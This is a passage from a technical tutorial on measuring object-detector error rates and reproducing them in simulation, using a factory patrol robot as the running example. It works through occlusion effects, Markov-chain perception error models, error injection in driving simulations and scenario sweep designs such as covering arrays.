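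### One average for unlike conditions

Occlusion, where something hides part of a person, greatly affects current detectors. Onyenweaku and colleagues report that YOLOv8x missed 3% of fully visible pedestrians and 27% of largely occluded ones in KITTI, a set of German street scenes. The overall miss rate therefore depends on the proportion of each group. If one person in ten is largely occluded and the rest are fully visible, it is 5.4%. In a factory full of crates, where half the people might be largely occluded, the same detector would miss 15%.

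With a threshold of 0.25, Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that hiding a hip, knee or ankle raised the miss rate by an average of 21 percentage points across the eight detectors, compared with 12 points for a shoulder, elbow or wrist and about 5 for an eye, ear or the nose. Posture had smaller effects. The detectors missed people with their legs together 7 points more often than people in mid-stride, and missed people seen from the side more often than those seen from the front or back. A thief standing still behind a waist-high crate combines several of these conditions. The figures come from ordinary cameras on streets, so they don't give the rates for an infrared camera in a factory, but they suggest which conditions to measure there.

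A low overall error rate can hide a high error rate in a condition that is rare in the test. The SMIRK detector missed 0.14% of pedestrians in the internal test but 22% in the 778 images where the pedestrian touched the edge of the picture. Standard benchmarks may also leave out the most important cases. Feifel and colleagues point out that a widely used test subset, which selects pedestrians by their height in the image and how much of them is visible, can exclude someone standing directly in front of the car. They define a separate category for clearly visible pedestrians within 22 metres, the braking distance they calculate for a car at 30 km/h. Badithela (2024), in *Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems*, objects that ordinary confusion matrices count all objects equally although some errors are far more dangerous than others.

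Measuring the rates separately for every combination of conditions quickly uses up the data. Four poses, three distances, three levels of light and three degrees of occlusion give 108 combinations. A thousand volunteers would leave about nine in each, and even if the component missed none of those nine, its true miss rate could still be 28%. Larger road datasets have the same problem. Among the 682 pedestrians that Onyenweaku and colleagues analysed, only ten were heavily occluded and between five and ten metres away.

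### Borrowing from neighbouring conditions

Pooling estimates the error rate for a combination with few cases by also using data from similar combinations. Suppose the detector misses one of nine people who crouch in dim light at ten metres, a rate of 11%. In neighbouring combinations, such as crouching in slightly better light, it misses 4%. The developer might count the neighbours as 20 extra cases, which gives (1 + 0.04 × 20) / (9 + 20), or about 6%. If later recordings raise the total to ten misses in 90 cases, the same calculation gives about 10%, because the combination's own data now outweigh the neighbours.

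Logistic regression does this for all the combinations at once. It fits an equation such as

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁ × distance + *b*₂ × occlusion + *b*₃ × darkness

where *p* is the miss rate. The developer then has to estimate a handful of coefficients rather than 108 separate rates. The equation also separates conditions that tend to occur together. In Onyenweaku and colleagues' data, occluded pedestrians were on average 16.9 metres away and visible ones 13.2, so a simple comparison would blame occlusion for some of the effect of distance.

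Both methods assume that similar conditions produce similar error rates, which Grimm and colleagues warn against taking for granted. If the detector fails badly only when somebody crouches in dim light beside a warm motor, pooling will hide the failure. The developer decides where the volunteers go, so it can at least place more of them in the combinations where a miss would matter most and check whether the pooled estimate holds there. The measured conditions may also leave out something important. In the SAFARI missions, an object's size in the image didn't fully explain how often the detector found it, because background contrast, lighting and lens flare also mattered.

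False positives need to be broken down by their own set of conditions. Khoshkdahan and colleagues couldn't break them down by pose, because no person is actually there in a false positive. The developer of the patrol robot can break them down by place and circumstance, such as whether the forklift has just been running.

### Errors per look and errors per event

So far, each image has counted as one look, but the procurer's 80% target is for intrusions. Whether a given miss rate per look meets that target can depend on whether the misses are spread over everybody or all fall on the same people. The developer therefore has to count misses per event as well. Fifty volunteers who each walk past the camera for two seconds provide 1,000 looks but only 50 events.

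Long gaps in detection can also matter within one event. Piazzoni and colleagues distinguish short gaps from long ones because a car can usually cope when an object goes undetected for one frame, but may not when it goes undetected for several seconds. The SMIRK requirements address this by allowing at most 3% of all runs of five consecutive frames to contain two or more misses.

The same distinction applies to false positives. At ten images a second, a false positive rate of 1% means 360 false reports an hour. If they all come from one motor that the robot passes once an hour, the guard may have to deal with only one false alarm an hour, but if they are scattered around the factory, there could be hundreds. The simulation will have to reproduce errors that persist over time, so the developer should record when and where each error occurred as well as the totals.

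### Wrong labels and artificial images

People who label images also make mistakes. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 boxes marked as people are really coats on hooks, and the detector correctly ignores them. Then 10 of the 20 misses the test counted would be labeling errors. The true miss rate would be 10 out of 990, or about 1%, so mislabeling 1% of the boxes would have roughly doubled the measured rate.

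Errors in the other direction, where the labeller overlooks a person, are harder to notice. If the labeller misses a man crouching in a dark corner and the detector finds him, the test counts a false positive, and a reviewer of the detector's apparent mistakes can correct the label. If the detector misses him too, there is no disagreement to review, and the miss is not counted. Both have trouble with people who are hard to see in an infrared image, so the measured miss rate will tend to be too low. In staged recordings, the developer can avoid this by labelling from a script that records where each volunteer was, rather than from the image alone.

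Labels can be questionable even on artificial images, where the program that draws them has each person's exact position. The SMIRK developers generated all their images this way, which let them test their detector on more than 300,000, and they found at least one questionable label. A single visible pixel below a pedestrian's arm had apparently made the labelled box much larger than the visible part of the person, so the detector's smaller box counted as an error.

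A more serious difficulty is that error rates measured on artificial images may not hold for the real sensor. *PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments in which Talwar and colleagues trained and tested detectors on real and artificial images and found that the detectors didn't transfer well between the two. An artificial infrared image would also have to show the correct temperature for every surface, including a motor that is still cooling and a steel cabinet that reflects the guard's body heat.

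Real images from somewhere else can also mislead. Onyenweaku and colleagues took a detector trained on the German KITTI images and tested it on 350 frames of street scenes in Lagos. Its accuracy, on a standard scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.88 on the German test images to 0.45. A detector trained on CityPersons, a different set of street images, scored 0.74 on the same Lagos frames. The datasets differ in their cameras, size and labelling rules as well as their location, so the cause of the drop is unclear. A supplier's published error rate is therefore a poor substitute for a test in the factory. Artificial images can still help the developer find conditions that may cause errors, which volunteers can act out in front of the real camera.

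## Reproducing component errors inside the simulation

A simulator stores the exact position of every object. If the patrol robot's software received these positions directly, the simulated robot would detect every thief in view and never mistake a motor for one. The developer therefore puts a perception error model between the simulated factory and the software. The model takes the true scene and removes, adds or moves people about as often as the real camera and detector make those errors. The software that chooses where to drive and when to raise the alarm is the same as in the real robot.

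### Errors instead of images

In *PEM*, Piazzoni and colleagues give this idea a general definition. Let W be the true list of objects around a vehicle and W′ the list that its sensors and perception software produce. Then

W′ = W + E

where E is the perception error. A perception error model is any function that takes W and returns an approximation of W′. The vehicle's decision software sees only W′, so the developer can replace the real sensors with the model and leave that software alone.

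For the patrol robot, each simulated look at the factory has five steps:

1. The simulator lists the people near the robot, with each person's distance, direction, posture and visible fraction.
2. For each person, the model looks up the miss rate in those conditions and draws a random number, which determines whether the detector reports them.
3. The model shifts the position of each reported person by a random error of the measured size.
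4. The model adds people who are not there, at the measured false positive rate.
5. The robot's software acts on the resulting list, and the simulator moves the robot and everyone else before the next look.

An error can affect everything that follows because the robot acts on it. If the error model adds a false detection of a person beside a motor, the robot drives over to confront the supposed intruder, and a thief at the other end of the building has an extra minute. Counting the detector's mistakes on recordings can't show these effects.

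The usual alternative to an error model is to render synthetic sensor data. The simulator draws the image that the camera would take, and the real detector processes it. Piazzoni and colleagues point out that rendering images at the real camera's resolution and rate takes a lot of computing, and that the result is only as good as the models of both the sensor and the surroundings. An error model takes less computing because it needs only a few random numbers per object.

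One clear advantage of rendering is that the detector makes its own mistakes, including kinds that nobody has measured. But it may not make the same mistakes on rendered images as on real ones. Piazzoni and colleagues note that to judge whether the false positives from rendered images are realistic, the developer must know how false positives on real images are distributed, so the developer still has to measure them.

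Innes and Ramamoorthy used error models to estimate how often an automatic braking system would fail. They argue that realistic images are unnecessary as long as the decision software receives input with the right distribution of errors. This is reasonable, but matching the distribution requires much more than matching the averages.

### The patrol robot with independent errors

Suppose the robot checks for people about every seven seconds, or about 500 times during an hour's patrol of an empty factory. An intruder is in view for five checks. The detector misses a person in 20% of the checks when one is in view, and reports a person in 0.1% of the checks when no one is there. These numbers are illustrative. For simplicity, suppose also that every false report causes a false alarm.

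The simplest error model draws each look independently. If the robot acts on a single detection, it misses an intruder only when all five looks fail, so the share it detects is

1 − 0.2⁵ = 99.97%

A patrol is free of false alarms only if all 500 empty looks are correct, so the share of patrols with a false alarm is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ = 39%

Guards would soon ignore such a robot. A better detector could help, but its false positive rate would have to fall to 0.002% to limit false alarms to one patrol in a hundred. By the rule of three, showing a rate that low requires testing the detector on about 150,000 independent empty images without an error.

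Changing the alarm rule is much easier. If the robot raises an alarm only after two detections in a row, it misses an intruder whenever no two consecutive looks both succeed. This happens 5.8% of the time, so the robot detects about 94% of intruders. An empty patrol has 499 pairs of consecutive looks, and both looks in a pair are wrong with probability 0.001², so about 0.05% of patrols, or one in 2,000, have a false alarm. The robot now exceeds the 80% detection target and meets almost any limit on false alarms that a buyer might set.

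### When errors repeat

These results depend on the errors being independent. If the detector instead always finds people who walk and never finds people who crouch, and one intruder in five crouches, it still misses the intruder in 20% of looks. But five looks at a crouching intruder are no better than one, so detection can't exceed 80% under either alarm rule. At best, the robot exactly meets the procurer's limit, and any other error will make it fail.

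False positives can repeat as well. Suppose they all come from one warm machine, which is running and in view for five looks on one patrol in ten, and the detector misreads it on every look. That makes 5 false positives in the 5,000 looks of ten patrols, which is again 0.1%. Waiting for a second detection no longer helps, because the detector repeats the mistake on the next look. The robot causes a false alarm on 10% of patrols, two hundred times as many as with independent errors.

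Real errors are often somewhere in between, and a two-state Markov chain can represent them. In a Markov chain, the chance of each next state depends only on the current state, which here is either "detected" or "missed". If the detector has a 5% chance of missing a person it detected at the previous look, and an 80% chance of missing one it missed at the previous look, it still misses 20% of looks in the long run, but the misses come in runs that last five looks on average. The chance of missing an intruder in all five looks is then 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or 8.2%, compared with 0.03% for independent errors.

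The detector has the same two error rates in every row of this table.

| How the errors occur | Robot acts on one detection | Robot waits for two in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 99.97% of intruders detected | 94.2% detected |
| Misses in runs of five looks on average | 91.8% detected | 86.7% detected |
| All misses on crouching intruders | 80% detected | 80% detected |
| Independent false positives | False alarm on 39% of patrols | 0.05% of patrols |
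| All false positives from one machine | 10% of patrols | 10% of patrols |

A developer who gave the simulator only the two rates would get the results for independent errors and conclude that waiting for a second detection solves the problem. The real robot might then miss a fifth of intruders and disturb the guard on one patrol in ten. The SMIRK detector's misses were clustered, which also suggests that independence is a poor default assumption.

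### A model fitted to recorded drives

Piazzoni and colleagues fitted chains of this kind to real recordings from nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 twenty-second drives in Boston and Singapore. Annotators had marked the true objects in these drives twice a second. Piazzoni and colleagues replayed the sensor data through the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, and compared the objects it reported with the annotations.

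A car's perception errors depend on where an object is and how much of it is hidden. The model therefore divides the car's surroundings into zones, each covering 30 degrees of direction and 10 metres of distance, and combines each zone with four levels of visibility. Every combination has its own two-state chain, whose probabilities are basically counts. In any one combination, the chance of losing a detected object is

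(times a detected object was missed next) / (all cases that started with a detected object)

If the chain produces a detection, the model adds a position error drawn from a normal distribution. Each combination needs seven numbers: two for the chain, a mean and a spread for each of the distance and direction errors, and the correlation between those two errors. Some combinations have very little data, so a smoothing method pulls their values towards those of adjacent zones with the same visibility. A zone with no data gets the average of its neighbours' values.

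The researchers fitted three versions of the model, for a car with only a front camera, a car with only lidar (a laser scanner), and a car with camera, lidar and radar. They then let Apollo's decision software drive a simulated car with each version in three scenarios. In the first, a pedestrian steps into the road. In the second, the car catches up with a slower vehicle, and the third combines both. They ran each version 500 times in each scenario and treated a gap of less than 1 metre as seriously as a collision. The table gives the share of runs with a gap that small.

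| Scenario | Camera only | Lidar only | All sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Slower vehicle ahead | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

The camera-only car detected the pedestrian about as often as the other two. It failed mainly because its position errors were so large that Apollo did not predict the collision. Someone comparing only miss rates would have thought the three cars about equally safe. The rule for matching detections to objects probably contributed to the similar miss rates. Piazzoni and colleagues accepted matches up to 10 metres from the true object, so a pedestrian in the road whom the software placed on the far pavement would still count as detected.

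The camera-only car also did better with both hazards present than with the pedestrian alone. The researchers say Apollo drives more slowly when there are two potential obstacles, which left it more time. A unit test of the camera could not have revealed this effect, because it depends on the driving software.

The probabilities in such a chain apply only to a fixed time step. If a developer measures a chain on images half a second apart and then runs it ten times a second, gaps in detection will last only a fifth as long as they should. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a continuous-time chain, which gives the rates per second at which misses begin and end, so the developer can run it at any time step.

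A more serious gap for the patrol robot is that the model in *PEM* generates no false positives, because it computes errors only for objects that are really in the scene. Piazzoni and colleagues give this as an example of their approach's main limitation, which is that the developer has to define and model each type of error explicitly. A robot tested with this model could never mistake a warm motor for a person and confront it, so it would stay within the limit on false alarms much more easily. The developer would have to add a separate source of false detections. A sensible design would attach one to each warm machine in the simulated factory, each with its own chain, so that a false detection stays in one place for a realistic time instead of appearing briefly at random places in the building.

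Delay is easier to add. *CoPEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2022) extends error models to cars that also receive reports from roadside sensors, and it simulates a slow connection by applying the error model to the scene as it was a moment earlier. If the patrol robot's detector takes half a second to report and the thief runs at 3 metres per second, the robot always aims 1.5 metres behind him. For hidden objects, the paper sets the chance of detection equal to the visible fraction, so the car always detects a fully visible pedestrian and detects a half-hidden one half the time. This rule is convenient when there are no measurements, but it is not a measurement itself. The paper uses it to study occlusion rather than to imitate a particular detector.

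Piazzoni and colleagues consider an error model valid only if the vehicle behaves much the same with the model as with its real sensors. They describe work by Sadeghi and colleagues, who could check this entirely in simulation because they had fitted their model to a simulated lidar. For a model fitted to real recordings, the same check requires physical tests. Without physical tests, the developer can still compare the size and distribution of the simulated and real errors. Piazzoni and colleagues consider this comparison easier but less convincing.

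### Calculating the result without random runs

When a task has few enough states, the developer can calculate the probability of success instead of estimating it from many simulated runs. The 94% for two detections in a row was calculated this way. After each look, the robot has either just missed the intruder, made one detection and is waiting for another, or raised the alarm. Each look detects the intruder with probability 0.8, so the probabilities of these states change with each look as follows.

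| After look | Last look missed | One detection so far | Alarm raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 16% | 64% |
| 3 | 7.2% | 16% | 76.8% |
| 4 | 4.6% | 5.8% | 89.6% |
| 5 | 2.1% | 3.7% | 94.2% |

Badithela and colleagues do the same for a whole vehicle, starting from a confusion matrix. They write the requirement in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, such as "the car never stops before the crossing". For each state the vehicle can be in and each label the detector might produce, their algorithm finds the state the controller would take the vehicle to next and adds that label's probability to the transition. The result is a Markov chain for the vehicle that includes its detector's errors. A program called a probabilistic model checker then computes the probability that the chain meets the requirement.

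In their example, the road is a row of 65 cells, and a car has to stop in cell 56 because there is a pedestrian on the pavement by cell 57. In the case they work out by hand, the car begins in cell 1 at a speed of 10 cells per step and can change its speed by only one unit at a time. Since 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55, it has to slow down at every step to stop in the right place. The detector labels the pedestrian correctly with probability 10/15, as some other object with probability 2/15, and as an empty pavement with probability 3/15. The controller slows down for an object as well as for a pedestrian, but only to a speed of 1. Either label is therefore good enough for the first nine steps, while the last step needs the correct one:

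(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 = 0.0895

The paper prints 0.895, evidently because of a misplaced decimal point. The probability can't exceed 10/15, the success rate of the last step alone. With the decimal point corrected, the car stops for the pedestrian in about 9% of approaches rather than 90%.

The calculation assumes that the detector's errors are independent from one step to the next, which makes the car look worse here. If the detector kept its first label throughout the approach, the car would stop whenever that label was "pedestrian", which is 67% of the time. The car needs ten acceptable labels in a row, so it does better if the labels stay the same. Repeated misses made the patrol robot's results worse because it needed only one success among several detection attempts. Whether assuming independence is optimistic or cautious therefore depends on the task.

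### Keeping an aircraft on the centre line

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar method to an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. A neural network uses a camera image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and how far its nose is turned to the left or right. The system fails if the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

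The researchers ran the network on 11,108 images and sorted its estimates into five positions and three headings. The confusion matrix below shows the heading results as percentages.

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The network recognises headings to the left much better than headings to the right, and the researchers suggest that the camera's position may be the reason. It read 211 of the 1,972 images with a heading to the right as headings to the left. It confused the left side of the centre line with the right in only eight images. The researchers' claim that the network makes no blatant errors, such as confusing the two sides of the line, is therefore nearly true for position but not for heading.

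The paper includes the modelled aircraft's movement rules, so readers can trace how these errors affect its behaviour. An aircraft on the centre line and pointing straight ahead should not turn. In the model, it turns in about 39% of steps, more often to the right than to the left, because the network often classifies "straight" as "left". If the network then classifies the new heading as left too, the aircraft can turn right again and exceed the permitted angle. The probability of exceeding it within two steps is about 1%.

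This figure is again correct only if the misreadings are unrelated. If low sun caused the first one, the sun will still be low a moment later, and the risk of a second wrong turn will be higher than the matrix implies. The researchers assume that their images are independent samples from conditions that don't change over time, and they describe relaxing this assumption as a difficult task for future work.

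They also modelled a run-time guard, a check on the network's internal activity that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. Of the 11,108 images, 82.1% passed. On those, the network got the heading right 76% of the time instead of 70%, and the position right 65.8% of the time instead of 62.4%. When an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it aborts after a set number of failures in a row. The guard made both kinds of failure less likely, and the probability of aborting was very small. If failed checks are independent, three in a row happen 0.6% of the time (0.179³). But if glare causes a failure, the next two images will probably fail too, and the aircraft will abort more often than the model predicts.

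The entries in a confusion matrix are estimates, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also fed the image counts into a tool that returns a confidence interval for the probability of failure. Calculating a single probability took less than a tenth of a second even with their time limit set to 30 steps, but the tool could not compute the intervals within two hours when the limit was above 4.

Yan and colleagues replace the calculation with a proof. They model a car that follows another at a set distance, with random missed detections and measurement noise. They derive a condition under which the average squared deviation from the desired state stays bounded, and design controllers that satisfy it. They object that simulation can never cover every driving situation, whereas a proof holds for everything the model describes. Their proof requires the assumption that the deviation follows linear equations.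 They also consider only misses and noise, not false detections that could make the car brake for something that isn't there.

A factory with forty crates, a moving guard and a thief who reacts to the robot has too many states for a table like the one above, and it is hardly linear. Exact methods are still useful for parts of the task. The developer can calculate what the alarm rule should achieve with a given chain and compare that with the simulation's answer, since a mismatch means the simulation has a bug.

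### Which errors cause collisions

No developer can measure every kind of error equally well, so it helps to know which ones matter most. To study this, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, added errors to the output of a simulated car's perception system. They call all such errors hallucinations, including missed objects. The car has to cross a one-way street without traffic lights while five other cars with right of way approach from the left. They ran this crossing 18,356 times, 9,661 with injected errors and 8,695 without, as a baseline.

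The researchers compare the odds of a collision, meaning the number of runs with a collision divided by the number without. The baseline odds were about 0.01, so five times those odds means a collision in roughly one run in twenty.

| Injected error | Collision odds, as a multiple of the baseline |
|---|---|
| One car missed | 5.20 |
| A blind region on the left | 4.92 |
| All positions rotated around the car | 2.52 |
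| A car that isn't there | 2.23 |
| Delayed information | 1.81 |
| All distances scaled up or down | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

Effects varied widely around the average for each kind of error. Rotating the perceived positions 25 degrees to the right raised the odds to 7.2 times the baseline, while no rotation to the left had a significant effect. A delay of about 0.3 seconds made no significant difference, but a delay of about 0.6 seconds tripled the odds. Missing or falsely detecting the first approaching car raised the odds about sixfold, whereas the same errors with the third car reduced them to a quarter of the baseline. The researchers attribute most of these differences to the layout of the crossing, where traffic comes only from the left.

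The result for scaled distances doesn't show that such errors are harmless, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.68 to 2.74, so the true effect could be a reduction or nearly a threefold increase. The error was also proportional to each car's distance from the crossing, so it shrank to nothing as the car arrived. A fixed error of a few metres might have been much more dangerous. In Piazzoni and colleagues' experiment, position errors were the main reason the camera-only car nearly always got too close to the pedestrian.

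Both the frequency and the duration of errors affected the odds of a collision. When the probability of an error was 1% or 5%, the odds did not differ significantly from the baseline. They were 2.4 times as high as the baseline at 10%, 3.5 times at 25%, and 8.5 times at 50%. Errors that lasted for a whole run multiplied the odds by 3.9, compared with 2.3 for intermittent errors.

Nascimento and colleagues also measured how close the car came to the nearest other vehicle, but these results are harder to believe. The minimum distance averaged 8.62 metres in the baseline and 1.73 metres less in runs where a lasting error could occur. The simulation made only one random draw at the start of each of those runs, with an error probability between 1% and 50%, so on average only about 18% of them contained an error. Even if the distance had fallen to zero in every run with an error, the average would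 have dropped by less than 1.6 metres, so something else must have differed between the baseline and the other runs. The collision results seem less affected, since the odds of a collision at an error probability of 1% were no higher than in the baseline. The researchers recommend that future studies report how many errors actually occurred.

The simulation used one crossing, a deliberately simple controller, and error rates that were chosen rather than measured, so the resulting multiples can't predict how often a real car would crash. They are better evidence that developers should find out how long errors last and which objects they affect, because both changed the outcome in this simulation.

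### What the two rates leave out

False negative and false positive rates don't specify how long an error lasts, where the detector places a person, or which errors occur together. The developer can get much of this information from the recordings used to measure the rates.

The developer can estimate the timing of misses from the labelled videos by counting how often a miss follows a detection and how often it follows another miss. These frequencies give the probabilities for a two-state chain. The developer should also time how long a report takes to reach the decision software. To measure position error, the developer compares the labelled and reported locations of each detected person, separately for different distances and degrees of occlusion. An error of a metre is acceptable if the robot only has to drive towards the intruder, but not if it has to stop within three feet of him.

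Correlation is the hardest to reproduce, partly because a chain doesn't capture all of it. In a chain, every run of misses eventually ends, but an intruder who stays crouched may go undetected for his whole visit. The simulation should therefore draw each intruder's habits once, when he enters, and keep them until he leaves. Similarly, a machine that looks like a person tonight will probably look like one tomorrow, so the simulation should give each machine its own false positive rate instead of using one average for all of them.

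Errors can also be correlated across repeated attempts and between components. Suppose the RFID reader misses the guard's pass in 2% of attempts and the robot tries three times before raising the alarm. If the errors are independent, all three attempts fail in 0.0008% of encounters. But if the reader misses the pass because the guard keeps it in a metal case, the second and third attempts will fail too. A steel cabinet could block the reader and hide the guard's legs from the camera at the same time, and a simulation that draws the two components' errors separately would make this combination much too rare.

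Data from fifty volunteers won't reveal all of these patterns. Where the data are insufficient, the developer can run the same scenarios twice, once with independent errors and once with errors that persist for the whole encounter, while keeping the average rates the same. If the robot passes only when the errors are independent, the developer needs to measure whether real errors persist during an encounter.

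## Sweeping the conditions and reading the results

Once the simulated factory works, the developer has to choose which patrols to run. Every run needs a value for each listed condition, such as the light level, the thief's walking speed and the gap between crates. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) calls a set of ranges a logical scenario and a set of exact values a concrete scenario. A sweep is a set of concrete scenarios chosen to cover a logical scenario.

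The most obvious choice is a full grid, in which the developer picks a few levels of each condition and runs every combination. Ten conditions at five levels each give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625 runs. At a minute of computing per run, one computer would need more than 18 years, and an eleventh condition would multiply that by five. A grid also never tests the values between its levels. If the five walking speeds are 0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3 m/s, a robot that loses people only between 1.6 and 2.2 m/s will pass every run. Grids are therefore best for examining two or three conditions closely.

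### Random and evenly spread runs

In uniform random sampling, the developer draws a value for each condition from its range, with every value equally likely, and draws afresh for the next run. Suppose the robot always fails in a region that takes up a share *v* of all the possible conditions. Each run misses that region with probability 1 − *v*, so the chance that at least one of *n* runs hits it is

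1 − (1 − *v*)^*n*

For a region of 0.1%, about 3,000 runs give a 95% chance of a hit, which is the rule of three again.

The number of conditions doesn't appear in the formula, which is the main advantage of random runs over a grid. But *v* gets smaller as more conditions have to coincide to cause a failure. If the robot fails only when four conditions each fall in a particular fifth of their ranges, *v* is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, and the developer needs about 1,900 runs for the same 95% chance. If a fifth condition also has to coincide, the number rises to about 9,400.

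Random values also clump. If the developer draws ten walking speeds and divides the range into ten equal bands, about a third of the bands will be empty on average. Latin hypercube sampling prevents this. For ten runs, the developer divides every condition's range into ten bands, takes one value from each band, and shuffles each condition's values separately. The first run uses the first value on every shuffled list, the second run uses the second, and so on. Every band of every condition then appears exactly once. The method doesn't guarantee an even spread of combinations, so all the slow thieves could still end up in the dim runs by chance.

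Low-discrepancy sequences also spread the runs over combinations of conditions. One example, the Halton sequence, uses a different prime number for each condition. The first five values are at 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8 and 5/8 of the range for the prime 2, and at 1/3, 2/3, 1/9, 4/9 and 7/9 for the prime 3. Each new value lands in one of the widest remaining gaps, so the developer can stop at any point or keep adding runs. With a Latin hypercube, the developer has to fix the number of runs beforehand.

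The simplest Halton sequence works badly when there are many conditions. The ninth and tenth conditions use the primes 23 and 29, so their values rise together for the first 22 runs, and none of those runs combines a low value of one with a high value of the other. Developers usually scramble the sequence to avoid this.

Spreading runs evenly across the operating conditions mostly makes the estimated share of failures more precise. It does little to help find a small failure region that depends on many conditions. If such a region covers 0.1% of the sampled space, 3,000 runs will hit it three times on average, whether they are chosen by random sampling, a Latin hypercube or a scrambled Halton sequence.

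### Covering every pair

Most failures may depend on only a few conditions at once. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) cites studies of real software in which testing two-way to four-way combinations could find more than 90% of failures. A covering array is a list of runs that includes every combination of values for any *t* conditions. If *t* is 2, the array is called pairwise.

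In an example from NIST, four conditions with two values each need only five runs instead of 16, and no smaller array exists. For the factory, the array could look like this.

| Run | Lights | Thief | Crates | Forklift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dim | Upright | Sparse | Cold |
| 2 | Dim | Crouching | Dense | Warm |
| 3 | On | Upright | Dense | Warm |
| 4 | On | Crouching | Sparse | Warm |
| 5 | On | Crouching | Dense | Cold |

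Any two columns contain all four combinations of their values, though some combinations of three are missing.

For ten conditions at five levels each, a pairwise array needs at least 25 runs, because any two conditions have 25 combinations. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019) gives 29 as the exact minimum for seven such conditions, so ten need at least 29. This is still far fewer than the 9.8 million runs needed to test every combination.

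Covering larger combinations of conditions takes more runs. NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)* lists an array that covers every four-way combination of ten conditions with six levels each in 3,713 runs, while a full grid needs about 60 million. For twenty conditions, the array has 6,015 runs and the grid has 3.7 quadrillion. Developers can download ready-made arrays. Grömping, in *Covering Arrays for Practitioners*, counts 21,964 in NIST's library but notes that some have substantially more runs than the best known arrays.

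There is some evidence that combinations of conditions matter for object detectors. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) describes a detector that found both a car and a pedestrian when the car and the pedestrian's trousers were blue. When both were white, it missed the car. With a different model of white car, it found the car but missed the pedestrian. Testing one colour or one model at a time could easily have missed these failures.

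*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) reports that a tool based on *t*-way combinations also found numerous failures in Apollo, a complete driving software system. But a pairwise array of about 30 runs is too small to measure how often a robot fails. If three of 29 runs fail, the 95% interval for the share of runs that fail is about 4% to 26%, and that assumes the runs are a random sample, which they aren't.

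### Running the same conditions again

The simulated camera and RFID reader make mistakes at random, so one run isn't enough to tell whether the robot works reliably under a given set of conditions. If the robot misses a thief at a certain spot in 20% of attempts, a single run there has an 80% chance of passing. The developer needs 14 runs there for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

The earlier formula applies only if the robot always fails inside the failing region. If it fails there with probability *q*, each random run fails with probability *vq*. If the region is 0.1% and the robot fails there 20% of the time, the developer needs about 15,000 runs rather than 3,000.

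Some of the randomness may be unintended. In *Automated Testing of Robotic and Cyberphysical Systems*, Afzal (2021) ran 16 scenarios with a simulated mobile robot 20 times each and found that repeated runs often differed. She notes that robots are sensitive to small differences in timing. A few patrols are therefore worth running twice with the same random seed, the number from which the simulator generates its random draws. If the results differ, something other than the intended errors is varying.

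New conditions are the better use of the remaining runs for estimating the overall failure share, while repeats are better for finding out which conditions cause trouble. Suppose the robot never fails in half of the range and fails 40% of the time in the other half, so the true failure share is 20%. Running 1,000 different conditions once each gives an estimate with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, compared with about 2.3 points for running 100 conditions ten times each. A sensible compromise is to run every condition once, then repeat the ones that failed and their neighbours.

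### What a uniform sweep estimates

A uniform sweep estimates the share of the stated range in which the robot fails, which can differ greatly from how often it will fail at work. Suppose the procurer has extended the lighting range so that full sun makes up 20% of it. The robot fails in 10% of the sunny runs and in no others, so it fails in 2% of all runs in the sweep. If the factory is in full sun for 1% of the robot's working time, the robot will fail in 0.1% of its patrols. If the robot works by day under skylights and spends 60% of its time in full sun, it will fail in 6% of them.

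To convert the failure share into a rate in use, the developer weights each band of conditions by its share of real operation:

rate in use = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*f*ₖ

Here *f* is the share of runs that fail in a band, and *w* is the share of working time the robot spends there. Equivalently, the developer can weight each run by its band's share of working time divided by that band's share of the sweep. In the dark factory, a sunny run would then count as 0.01 / 0.2 = 0.05 runs, and in the bright one it would count as 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 runs.

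The weights also magnify some of the uncertainty. In a sweep of 1,000 runs, 200 are sunny and 20 of those fail, so the 95% interval for the failure rate in sunny conditions is 6.6% to 14.9%. In the bright factory, failures in the sun alone could therefore affect 4% to 9% of patrols. In the dark factory, the result depends almost entirely on the other 800 runs. None of those failed, so the upper limit on their failure rate is about 0.4%, four times the estimated rate of 0.1%. The developer would need many more runs without sun to confirm such a low rate.

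The formula also requires a known operating distribution, meaning how often each combination of conditions occurs. The developer can get the hours of sun from weather records and a light meter, but no factory has enough burglaries to show how often thieves crouch. The developer can instead calculate how common crouching would have to be to change the verdict. If the robot detects 95% of upright thieves and 60% of crouching ones, it meets the 80% target as long as no more than about 43% of thieves crouch. The procurer may be able to judge whether the share is likely to stay within that limit.

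Results for aircraft show how much the choice of cases matters. The ACAS X system warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) lists how often two aircraft still came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other in three sets of simulated encounters. The older system, TCAS, went through the same encounters.

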